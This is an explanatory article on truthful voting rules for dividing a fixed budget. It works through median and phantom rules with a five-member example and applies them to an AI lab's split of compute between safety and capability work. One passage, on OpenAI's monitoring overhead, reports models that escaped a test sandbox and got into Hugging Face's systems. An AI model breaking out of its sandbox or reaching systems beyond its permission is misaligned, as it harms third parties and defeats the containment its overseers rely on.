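# Truthful voting on how an AI lab divides its compute between safety and capability work

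## The problem of dividing compute by vote

Budget aggregation is the part of voting theory about splitting a fixed budget among several purposes when the voters want different splits. Each voter states their preferred split, and a rule combines these into one. Cities have used such methods to let residents decide on public spending. An AI lab faces the same kind of problem when it divides its computing power between making its systems safer and making them more capable. It could let its staff or a governance body vote on the split, and would then need a voting rule, preferably one under which nobody gets a worse result by voting honestly.

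Compute is the work that a lab's chips can do in a given time. Training a large AI model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and smaller experiments, tests and serving paying customers use the same supply. A lab can add chips, but ordering them, securing electricity and building data centres takes a long time. Over a period such as a quarter, the supply is nearly fixed, so chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for others. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

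Safety work is, roughly, research meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to catch them when they do not. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying what goes on inside them, and building monitors. Capability work is research and training meant to make the systems able to do more. Many projects do both, so someone has to decide what counts as safety work before anyone can vote on its share. A share of compute is also different from a share of effort. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the company said safety research does not usually need compute on the scale of frontier training. So a voter who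 wants a tenth of the compute to go to safety may well still think safety is the most important thing the lab does.

### The model

There are n voters, m uses and a budget of b blocks. A use is any purpose on the ballot, and a block is the smallest amount of compute that the lab hands out. A split is a list of m nonnegative amounts that add up to b. Each voter has an ideal split p, the one they like best, and submits a ballot q, which may differ from p. A rule takes the n ballots and returns one split a. This notation roughly follows *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025). Most earlier papers set the budget to 1 and use fractions, which only changes the scale as long as blocks can be divided.

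In the model, a voter's dissatisfaction depends on one number, the ℓ1 distance (read "ell-one") between the outcome and the ideal split:

d(p, a) = Σⱼ |pⱼ − aⱼ|

The distance between a voter's ideal and the outcome is the sum, over all uses j, of the gap between what the voter wanted for that use and what it received, ignoring sign. Suppose a voter would like 8 blocks for safety, 10 for capability and 2 for serving customers, and the outcome is 4, 12 and 4. The gaps are 4, 2 and 2, so the distance is 8. Because the budget is fixed, every block missing from one use is an extra block in another, so the sum counts each misplaced block twice. *Allocating Public Goods via the Midpoint Rule* (Lindner, Nehring and Puppe, 2008) therefore divides by two to get the number of blocks that would have to move, here 4. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020)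 also uses the overlap between ideal and outcome, which is the number of blocks that went where the voter wanted them, here 4 + 10 + 2 = 16 of the 20. Less distance always means more overlap, so the two measures rank outcomes identically.

With only two uses, the number of safety blocks determines the number of capability blocks, so the distance between two divisions is twice the difference in their safety blocks. This measure treats a block too many as exactly as bad as a block too few, though real voters may not.

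### Five members and twenty blocks

Take a committee of five that has 20 blocks to divide between safety and capability. The members' ideal amounts for safety are 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks, and each wants the remainder to go to capability. The obvious rule is to take the mean of the ballots. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, call it a natural mechanism, and Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, use it as their baseline for what a project can fairly expect. Honest ballots add up to 32 safety blocks, so the mean gives safety 6.4 and capability 13.6. (Assume for now that the lab can hand out parts of a block.)

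The member who wants 8 is 1.6 blocks short. With five ballots, changing one moves the mean by a fifth of the change, so the member must add 8 to their ballot to close the gap. They report 16 instead of 8, which brings the total to 40 and the mean to exactly 8.

| Ideal safety blocks | ℓ1 distance when all are honest (safety gets 6.4) | ℓ1 distance after the false ballot (safety gets 8) |
|---|---|---|
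| 2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 16 | 19.2 | 16 |
| All five | 44.8 | 48 |

The exaggeration gives one member exactly the result they want, helps the colleague who wants even more safety work, and hurts the other three more than it helps those two. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) make the same complaint about the mean, using the example of a voter who wants a 60/40 division but votes 100/0 because the first project has little support among the other voters.

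The other members can vote strategically too. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, worked out the result when there are two uses. A voter looks at what the other ballots contribute to the mean. If that already exceeds the voter's ideal, the best ballot is zero. If it falls short by at least as much as one ballot can add, the best ballot is the whole budget. Another figure is best only in the narrow range between these cases. In the committee, one ballot can add at most 20/5 = 4 blocks to the outcome. The members who want 2, 2 and 4 end up voting zero, those who want 8 and 16 end up voting 20, and safety gets 40/5 = 8 blocks. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can gain by changing a ballot alone, and Renault and Trannoy show that the equilibrium outcome is unique.

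Nobody on the committee wants safety work to get all of the compute or none of it, yet in those five ballots three members voted for none and two for all. The members who want 2 and 4 cast identical ballots, and so did those who want 8 and 16, although the second pair disagree about 40% of the budget. This is a loss for an organisation, because a vote on compute is also a way for its leaders to find out what the staff think. A board could not tell from such ballots whether its researchers consider the safety share slightly too low or absurdly too low.

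The second problem affects individual members. The best ballot for the member who wants 8 is 16 if everyone else is honest. If the member who wants 16 has already moved to 20, the best ballot is 12, and a ballot of 16 would overshoot to 8.8. If all four colleagues have voted at the extremes, it is 20, and an honest ballot of 8 would leave safety with only 5.6. The best ballot depends on how others vote, so members who know more about their colleagues' votes, perhaps because they sit in more meetings, gain influence at the expense of those who simply answer the question.

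People do vote strategically when the stakes are clear. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, put participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, into groups of five that divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal split and earned more the closer the group's result came to it in ℓ1 distance. In the groups that used the mean, only 5.70% of ballots were honest, excluding the one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. Among participants who did not know the others' ideals, 21.05% of ballots were honest in the first round, but only 2.34% were by the fifth. Participants were less successful at finding the best lie. About 36% of all ballots matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and only about 11% did for a set of ideals in which some players had to back a project other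 than their favourite.

The strength of the effect outside such a set-up is less certain. Renault and Trannoy say an earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori found no strong misrepresentation and an outcome between the honest and the strategic one, but Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as evidence of extreme voting. Renault and Trannoy also point to a French training tax that firms may divide among schools and colleges as they like, so that the overall division is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Small firms in particular typically give everything to one institution. This fits the theory, though a firm that hires from only one school might honestly prefer to fund only that school.

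Renault and Trannoy, among others, defend the mean. It takes account of how far apart opinions are, so if one voter moves up by three blocks and another moves down by three, the result doesn't change. They also show that with two uses and a very large electorate, strategic voting shifts the result by at most about 21% of the budget. In the committee of five, the shift is 1.6 blocks out of 20, or 8%. But 21% of 20 blocks is a little over 4, and three of the five members each want to spend less than that on safety.

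### Truthful, anonymous, neutral

A truthful rule is one under which no voter, whatever the others report, gains by reporting anything but the ideal split. Write F for the rule and Q for the other voters' ballots. F is truthful if, for every voter, every ideal split p, every false ballot q and every Q,

d(p, F(p, Q)) ≤ d(p, F(q, Q)).

The papers also use the words "strategyproof" and "incentive compatible" for this. The condition is strong because it must hold for "every Q". Honesty is at least as good as any alternative whatever ballots colleagues cast, so a voter doesn't need to predict them. The condition is modest in that the inequality allows ties. A false ballot never helps the voter who casts it, but it may do them no harm. Freeman and colleagues describe the condition as a trade-off, in which a lie that brings one use closer to what the voter wants must push the others further from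 what the voter wants by at least as much in total.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that ignores the ballots and always gives each use the same amount is truthful, because no ballot changes the outcome. So is a rule that always adopts the chief executive's ballot. Two further conditions help explain what is wrong with such rules. A rule is anonymous if it treats voters alike, so that the outcome stays the same when two voters swap ballots. Adopting the chief executive's ballot is not anonymous, and neither is counting a head of research's ballot twice. A rule is neutral if it treats uses alike, so that if every voter swaps the safety and capability figures on the ballot, the two figures also swap in the outcome. A lab might deliberately give up neutrality by guaranteeing a minimum for safety but not for capability. The fixed equal split is both anonymous and neutral but still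 useless, so a good rule must also respond to what voters want.

The mean is anonymous, neutral and responsive, and lacks only truthfulness. In many other voting problems, this would be hard to fix because the only truthful rules are dictatorial. De Berg and colleagues note that budget aggregation with ℓ1 distance, however, allows truthful rules that are not dictatorial.

### Where the model comes from

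The statistician Francis Galton objected to averaging in 1907, before there was a theory of truthful voting. His letter to *Nature*, headed "One Vote, One Value", was about juries assessing damages and committees fixing a sum of money for some purpose, as Karl Pearson recounts in his *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton preferred the middle estimate because the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line quoted in Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations*. He was worried about eccentrics rather than liars, but an extreme number moves the average by the same amount whether or not it is sincere.

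Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues trace the formal study of combining whole distributions to Michael Intriligator's 1973 work. In this line of research, each person assigns probabilities to the alternatives, society averages them, and a random draw weighted by the averages picks one alternative. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) describes the two stages. Intriligator did not assume that people have preferences over the resulting distributions, so the question of whether they would lie could not arise.

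In 2008, Lindner and colleagues proposed choosing the split with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. They proved that no voter can gain by misreporting under this rule if satisfaction depends only on distance from the voter's ideal split, and gave examples of other preferences for which this fails. Goel and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2019, reached a similar result while building voting software for participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. They wanted each voter to respect the same budget limit that the city faces. Boston used their ballot officially in a youth vote in 2016. Freeman and colleagues then showed that the least-distance rule, with a suitable way of breaking ties, belongs to a large family of truthful rules, some of which are better for minorities. In 2025, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues studied which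 results still hold when the budget must be divided into whole units.

The papers on this voting model use public budgets as an example, along with other things that groups have to divide. Freeman and colleagues mention a conference day split between talks, posters and social events, and a government's mix of energy sources; Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues mention workshop hours and faculty hiring slots. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a lab when its opening sentence names "resource allocation within organizations" as one setting for the model. Applying the model to an AI lab's compute therefore goes beyond the published theory. The proofs do not depend on what is being divided, so they hold for chips as well as money. However, they assume that voters care only about ℓ1 distance and that the list of uses is settled before the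 vote, and a lab would have to check both assumptions for itself.

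## How AI labs divide compute now and who decides

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a figure for the compute they use for safety. The two figures are not comparable, because OpenAI reported the compute used to monitor particular work and Anthropic reported safety compute as a share of its research. Google DeepMind and Meta have published neither kind of figure. A committee voting on compute would usually want to know the current split first, but even for OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depends on what counts as safety and what total it is compared with.

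### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's 6% figure covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests, so safety research took less than 6% of Anthropic's total compute that week. IT之家 reports that Anthropic did not count projects that improve both capability and safety, or some of the compute for its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. Both exclusions lower the figure, which is why the company calls it conservative.

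Press accounts disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research and development compute that this AI-driven research used. IT之家 is probably right, because its article appeared within a day of Anthropic's post and describes the method in more detail, while the EconoTimes article is short and came five weeks later. If so, AI-driven research used at most about half of all research and development compute, since 12% of a larger share would exceed the 6% that all safety research used.

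One week of data is weak evidence for any conclusion, because a large training run that starts or ends midweek can shift the percentage without any change of policy. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor these figures. Anthropic chose compute for a practical reason, calling it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

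An invented example shows how much the choice of base matters. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish their compute allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and they sketch what a disclosure might look like. In their sketch, 64% of all compute goes to capability research and development, 4% to research and development that does little for capability, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 21% to serving customers. The other 7% is idle. Suppose that all the research that does little for capability is safety research. The lab could then report any of these figures:

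| What the lab counts as safety | What it compares this with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research and development | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research and development plus classifiers | 11.1% |

All four are correct. A voter who thinks "a tenth for safety" would be a large increase may be looking at the first row, while a colleague who thinks the lab already does that much may be looking at the last. People also disagree about what counts as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss a capability project.

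### OpenAI's 20% overhead

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The next month, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor its riskiest work with a new system, which adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

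Nobody should set this 20% beside Anthropic's 6% and conclude that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. An overhead is a ratio to the monitored work, which may be a small part of what the lab does. Let c be the fraction of compute, before monitoring, that the system covers. Monitoring then uses this share of the new total:

0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

If the system covers everything, the lab uses 20 units of compute on monitoring for every 100 units on other work, so monitoring takes 20/120, or 16.7%, of the total. If it covers 30%, the share is 6/106, or 5.7%. The overhead can't be converted into a share without a value for the coverage, c.

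Compute for monitoring and compute for safety research also change differently when a lab changes its plans. If OpenAI doubles the size of a monitored training run, the compute for monitoring doubles too, while a fixed allocation for safety research shrinks as a share of the total. A lab could therefore use more compute for monitoring every quarter because it was training more, without deciding to increase safety research.

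Before voting, the committee of five would have to decide whether monitoring comes out of the capability share or the safety share. Suppose it gives 8 of its 20 blocks to safety and 12 to capability, and all the capability work needs monitoring, which takes 20% as much compute as the work itself. If monitoring comes out of the capability share, the capability teams have 10 blocks for training and 2 for monitoring, and the safety researchers keep all 8 of theirs. If it comes out of the safety share, the capability teams can train with all 12 blocks, and monitoring uses 2.4 of the safety blocks. The same vote then leaves 5.6 blocks for safety research, 30% less than in the first case.

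### The 2023 pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

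After US senators asked about the pledge that summer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The 2023 announcement had instead committed a fixed stock of compute to one team's research problem. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept either version of the promise. The 2026 monitoring overhead, also 20%, doesn't show this either, because it measures something different.

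When a lab is growing fast, the size of a percentage pledge depends heavily on which date's compute it refers to. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the 2023 capacity stands in for the compute OpenAI had secured, 20% of it is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7% of capacity at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025. The word "secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. Similarly, committee votes for "8 blocks" and for "40%" allocate the same amount of compute on the day of the vote but may allocate very different amounts a year later.

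Outside auditors could settle arguments of this kind. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants labs to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research and development, safety research and outside customers, and wants third parties to check the reports. As of November 2026, he writes, labs had yet to set this up. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If they mean 6% of a lab's total compute, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety research share. Staff checking the result of an internal vote would have an easier job than outside auditors because they could look at the lab's own records.

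### Executives and parent companies

In the available accounts, executives decide how to divide compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided the split between research and products. He said the chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research portion among projects.

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has said in an interview that the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain minimum, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, describes the internal discussion about the rest as dynamic. The minimum covers model development as a whole, and nothing in Rao's remark indicates that part of it is reserved for safety research. EconoTimes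 notes that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work as one possible measure.

At some labs, the parent company makes part of the decision. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically receive their compute from their parent companies. Staff at such a lab could vote only on how to divide the compute the parent had already granted. Epoch AI tries not to count compute for the parents' core business, such as choosing which advertisements to show, but is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's work supports that business.

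Rao describes a choice between developing models and serving customers, and doesn't mention safety research separately. This affects how many uses belong on a ballot. Dean and Larsen give a second invented disclosure, for a lab that has deliberately slowed down. Capability work, in which they include customer traffic that feeds back into training, falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. In their example, much of the compute taken from capability work goes to customers. Committee members can't express a preference for that on a ballot that lists only safety and capability. If executives first fix the customers' share, the committee can divide the rest between two uses. If the committee also votes on the customers' share, it has three uses to consider, and some of the impossibility results that don't apply to a two-way vote become relevant.

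### What boards and safety committees can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's handling of safety and can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the business and kept its power to halt releases. But OpenAI has not described any power for the committee to decide how many chips the safety researchers get.

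Any influence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has on compute comes through the directors it picks. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design that Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority, and the trustees elect their own successors. Its choices have included Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Trust also comments on the company's record, most recently at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

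Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, October 2026). Going public is unlikely to bring votes on how it divides compute either, because shareholders of American companies elect directors but rarely vote on how managers divide resources.

No AI lab is publicly known to have asked its staff to vote on a compute split, or to have asked its directors to choose among several. Boards do approve budgets, and a budget can imply a split. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and a Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, unless the company's own rules require more. But directors vote yes or no on a budget that management has drafted, which leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the draft.

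Suppose the five committee members, who want 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 safety blocks, are a board. Safety now gets 1 block of 20, or 5%, and keeps it if the board rejects management's proposal. Each member votes for the proposal if it is closer to their ideal than 1 block is. The member who wants 4 is 3 blocks away from the current split, so they accept anything above 1 and below 7. The members who want 8 and 16 also accept everything in that range, which gives a majority of three. Management can therefore get either 2 blocks or 6 approved. Even though all five members vote honestly, management mostly chooses the outcome. Budget aggregation rules remove this power because they compute the split from the ballots, and nobody drafts a proposal.

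### How large a block is

Labs can count compute in very small units, usually chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Dean and Larsen propose that labs log the chip-hours of every job, along with the type of chip, the person responsible and, if an AI agent started the job, which agent. To add up hours on different chips, they suggest converting them to H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

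Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Over a 13-week quarter (2,184 hours), that fleet would provide about 3.8 billion H100-hours. If a lab divided that compute into 20 equal blocks, each would contain about 190 million H100-hours, the equivalent of running 87,000 H100s nonstop for the quarter. At $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, one block would cost about $370 million.

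Blocks that large are too coarse for the splits labs are likely to argue about. With 20 blocks, a committee that wanted to keep safety at 6% would have to choose between 5% and 10%. With 50, it could give safety exactly three blocks. A lab that allocates chip-hours has billions of units to divide, so for voting purposes its budget is practically continuous. The number of blocks also affects how far a voting rule can make truthful voting the best strategy, so a lab shouldn't leave that choice to whoever designs the form.

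Physical limits can force a lab to divide its compute into larger units. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for Anthropic's whole fleet at that time range from 1.11 to 1.3 million, depending on how much of it consists of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic assigned the campus as a unit, that one block would be more than a third of its compute. Large training runs create a similar problem because all their chips have to work together. A capability team whose planned run needs 9 blocks has to redesign it or wait if the team receives only 8 in the vote. Smaller experiments can run on whatever chips are free.

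Blocks of equal size may also differ in how useful they are to a team. Epoch AI converts between chips using the number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second. By that measure, a Trainium2 chip counts as about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about two and a half H100s. But a safety team that has written its software for Nvidia chips loses time if its 8 blocks turn out to be Trainium2. A lab could avoid this by giving each use the same mixture of chips, or by letting teams trade after the vote.

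The lab also has to decide which chips to count in the budget, b. Some chips are always idle because they are spares, have broken down or have only just arrived, and a lab that allocates them will deliver less compute than it promised. Other chips run the lab's models inside a cloud provider's own products, and Epoch AI points out that the lab may be unable to move these to research. The fleet also grows during the period, while the standard model assumes a "nearly fixed" supply. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and steady growth at that pace would add about a third every quarter. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so it should know in advance roughly what will arrive. It could set b to the capacity it expects over the quarter, or count only the chips in service on the first day and hold a second vote on the additions.

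## Splitting compute between two uses with median rules

If the ballot lists only safety and capability, the committee of five can vote on how many of the 20 blocks go to safety. Each member has a favourite number and is less satisfied the further the outcome is from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of the member's satisfaction rises to one peak and then falls. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that the voting rules that are truthful for people with these preferences are all versions of the median.

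### The plain median

The honest ballots, in order of size, are 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The median, or middle ballot, is 4, so safety gets 4 blocks and capability gets 16.

Under the mean, the member who wants 8 could get exactly 8 by reporting 16. Under the median, a report of 16 changes the list to 2, 2, 4, 16 and 16, and the middle number is still 4. Any other report of 4 or more also leaves the result at 4. A report below 4 lowers the result, which is the opposite of what this member wants. If the member reports 0, for example, the list becomes 0, 2, 2, 4 and 16, and safety gets 2. The members who want 2 can't lower the result by misreporting either, because reporting 0 changes nothing and reporting more than 4 raises the result.

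The median also has the smallest total ℓ1 distance of any split: 40 for the committee, compared with 44.8 for the honest mean. But the median ignores how much the minority wants. The two members who want more than 4 blocks could both ask for 20, and safety would still get 4. If three members wanted no safety work and two wanted all the compute to go to safety, safety would get nothing.

### Moulin's theorem

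Freeman and colleagues state Moulin's theorem for a budget with two uses. An anonymous and continuous rule is truthful if and only if there are n + 1 fixed numbers α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ such that, for all ballots q₁, …, qₙ,

safety's amount = med(q₁, …, qₙ, α₀, α₁, …, αₙ).

"Continuous" means that a tiny change in a ballot cannot make the outcome jump. The α's are phantom votes, which the lab chooses before the vote and counts as if extra members had cast them. With five members there are five ballots and six phantoms, so safety's share is the sixth smallest of the eleven numbers, and capability gets the rest.

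The rule depends heavily on where the phantoms are placed. Three phantoms at 0 and three at 20 cancel out, leaving the plain median. With all six at 10, the phantoms outnumber the members, so safety always gets 10 blocks. With five at 0 and one at 20, the outcome is the lowest ballot, so safety gets only as much as every member is willing to give it.

Every such rule is truthful for the same reason as the plain median, because the phantoms are fixed whatever anyone votes. Suppose the outcome is x and a member wants more than x. Their honest ballot is above x. If they replace it with another number above x, the median doesn't change. If they replace it with x or a lower number, the median can only stay the same or fall. The same argument in reverse applies to a member who wants less than x, and a member who wants exactly x has nothing to gain.

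The argument depends only on the direction in which the member wants to move the outcome. It therefore also holds for a member who minds a shortage of safety compute much more than an excess, so with two uses it does not require members to judge outcomes by ℓ1 distance.

It is less obvious that no other rules qualify. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, prove it by looking at one voter at a time:

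1. Hold four ballots fixed and let the fifth member try every possible ballot. Because the rule is continuous, the outcomes this member can bring about form an unbroken range, say from 4 to 8 blocks.
2. Because the rule is truthful, an honest ballot must produce the point in that range closest to the member's ideal. A member who wants 2 gets 4, and would also get 4 by reporting 0.
3. So every member whose ballot is below the outcome can move to 0, and every member above it can move to 20, without changing the result. (Ballots exactly at the outcome need a separate step.)
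4. The outcomes for ballots of 0 and 20 therefore determine the whole rule. Since the rule is anonymous, only the number of members who vote 20 matters. With five members that number runs from zero to five, which gives six outcomes, and these are the six phantoms.

So the phantom αₖ is the amount safety gets when k members want everything to go to safety and the others want nothing to.

Brandt and colleagues also show why the theorem needs continuity. With a single voter, a rule could give safety all 20 blocks if the ballot is 10 or more, and none otherwise. Under ℓ1 distance this rule is truthful because it always picks the nearer extreme, yet no set of phantoms produces it. It stops being truthful if preferences can be lopsided. Someone who wants 11 blocks but hates overspending would rather have 0 than 20, and so would report 9. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) prove in *New Characterizations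 of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that any rule that is truthful for every single-peaked preference is continuous.

### Uniform phantoms

Uniform phantoms are spread evenly from zero to the whole budget. For the committee they are 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Together with the ballots they make this list:

0, 2, 2, 4, 4, **8**, 8, 12, 16, 16, 20

The sixth number is 8, so safety gets 8 blocks, twice as much as under the plain median. The total ℓ1 distance rises from 40 to 48, because three members are further from what they want and only two are closer.

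Jennings and colleagues describe these rules in a way that is easier to explain to a committee. Under uniform phantoms, safety gets X% of the budget, where X is the largest number for which at least X% of members want safety to get X% or more.

| Safety blocks | Share of the budget | Members who want at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 45% | 20% |
| 12 | 60% | 20% |

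Two of the five members, or 40%, want safety to get at least 40% of the compute. Only one wants more, and one member in five is not enough to support a share of 45%, so safety gets 40%. Counting from the capability side gives the same split. Four members want capability to get at least 60% (12 blocks), but only three want it to get at least 65% (13 blocks), and three members are only 60% of the committee.

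A rule is proportional, in the weak sense that Freeman and colleagues use, if it divides the budget by headcount whenever each voter wants all of it for one use. The rule with uniform phantoms is the only proportional rule that is also anonymous, continuous and truthful. To prove this, note that if k of the five members vote 20 and the rest vote 0, the outcome is the phantom αₖ. A proportional rule must give safety k fifths of the budget, or 4k blocks, so αₖ must equal 4k, which fixes every phantom. Brandt and colleagues drop anonymity from the conditions, since proportionality already rules out favouring particular voters.

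Uniform phantoms are also Pareto optimal. With a phantom at 0 and another at 20, the outcome always lies between the lowest and highest ballots, so moving it in either direction would take it further from at least one member's ballot. The rule that puts all six phantoms at 10 is not Pareto optimal, because it gives safety 10 blocks even when all five members want 4.

A lab that votes on two uses can therefore choose a rule that is truthful, proportional and Pareto optimal. With three or more uses, no rule has all three properties under ℓ1 distance.

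Uniform phantoms also stay as close to the honest mean in the worst case as any truthful rule can. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) shows this, and shows that the ℓ1 distance between the two is never more than half the budget. For the committee, that is a gap of at most 5 blocks, because the ℓ1 distance counts each misplaced block twice, once for each use. The actual gap is 1.6 blocks, since the honest mean is 6.4 and uniform phantoms give 8. If three members wanted 8 blocks and two wanted 20, the gap would be 4.8, because the mean would be 12.8 and uniform phantoms would still give 8.

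### Where strategic voting under the mean ends up

Strategic voting under the mean also gave safety 8 blocks. This matches the result with uniform phantoms because, at equilibrium, members who want less than the outcome report 0 and members who want more report 20. If k of the five members report 20, the mean is 20k/5 = 4k, which is the kth uniform phantom.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove this for any number of voters. Their method is easy to do by hand. We list the ideals from highest to lowest (16, 8, 4, 2, 2), then go down the list, adding 4 blocks for each member, until the running total is at least as large as the next ideal. After one member the total is 4, which is less than the next ideal, 8. After two it is 8, which is more than the next ideal, 4, so we stop. The outcome is the smaller of the running total and the last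 ideal counted, which are both 8 here. Renault and Trannoy then show that this outcome always equals the median of the ideals and the running totals 4, 8, 12 and 16. Those totals are the uniform phantoms without the two at the ends, which cancel out.

Renault and Trannoy studied the mean as a way to protect minorities. They imagine a town that divides school funding between Arabic and Hebrew schools, with each family caring about only one kind. Majority voting would fund only the larger group's schools, while the mean gives both groups something even when everyone votes strategically. Suppose a minority wants to spend more on one use than the median voter does. They show that the minority gains from a switch to the mean if its share of the votes is larger than the share of the budget that majority voting would give to that use. On the committee, the two members who want more than 4 blocks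 for safety have 40% of the votes, and the plain median gives safety 20% of the compute, so switching to the mean raises safety's amount from 4 blocks to 8.

The worst-case gap of a quarter of the budget applies here too. Suppose 60% of a large electorate want 8 blocks and 40% want 20. Strategic voting under the mean moves the result from 12.8 to 8, a shift of 24% of the budget. The limit of about 21% in Renault and Trannoy's 2011 paper therefore cannot hold for every set of ideals.

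Other rules besides the mean also lead back to a median rule. *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura 2008) considers any anonymous, continuous rule that can produce every outcome and whose result always rises when one ballot rises. At equilibrium, every such rule gives the same result as a median with phantoms, where the phantoms are the rule's outcomes when k voters report the maximum and the rest report the minimum. At that equilibrium, no group can change its ballots in a way that benefits all its members.

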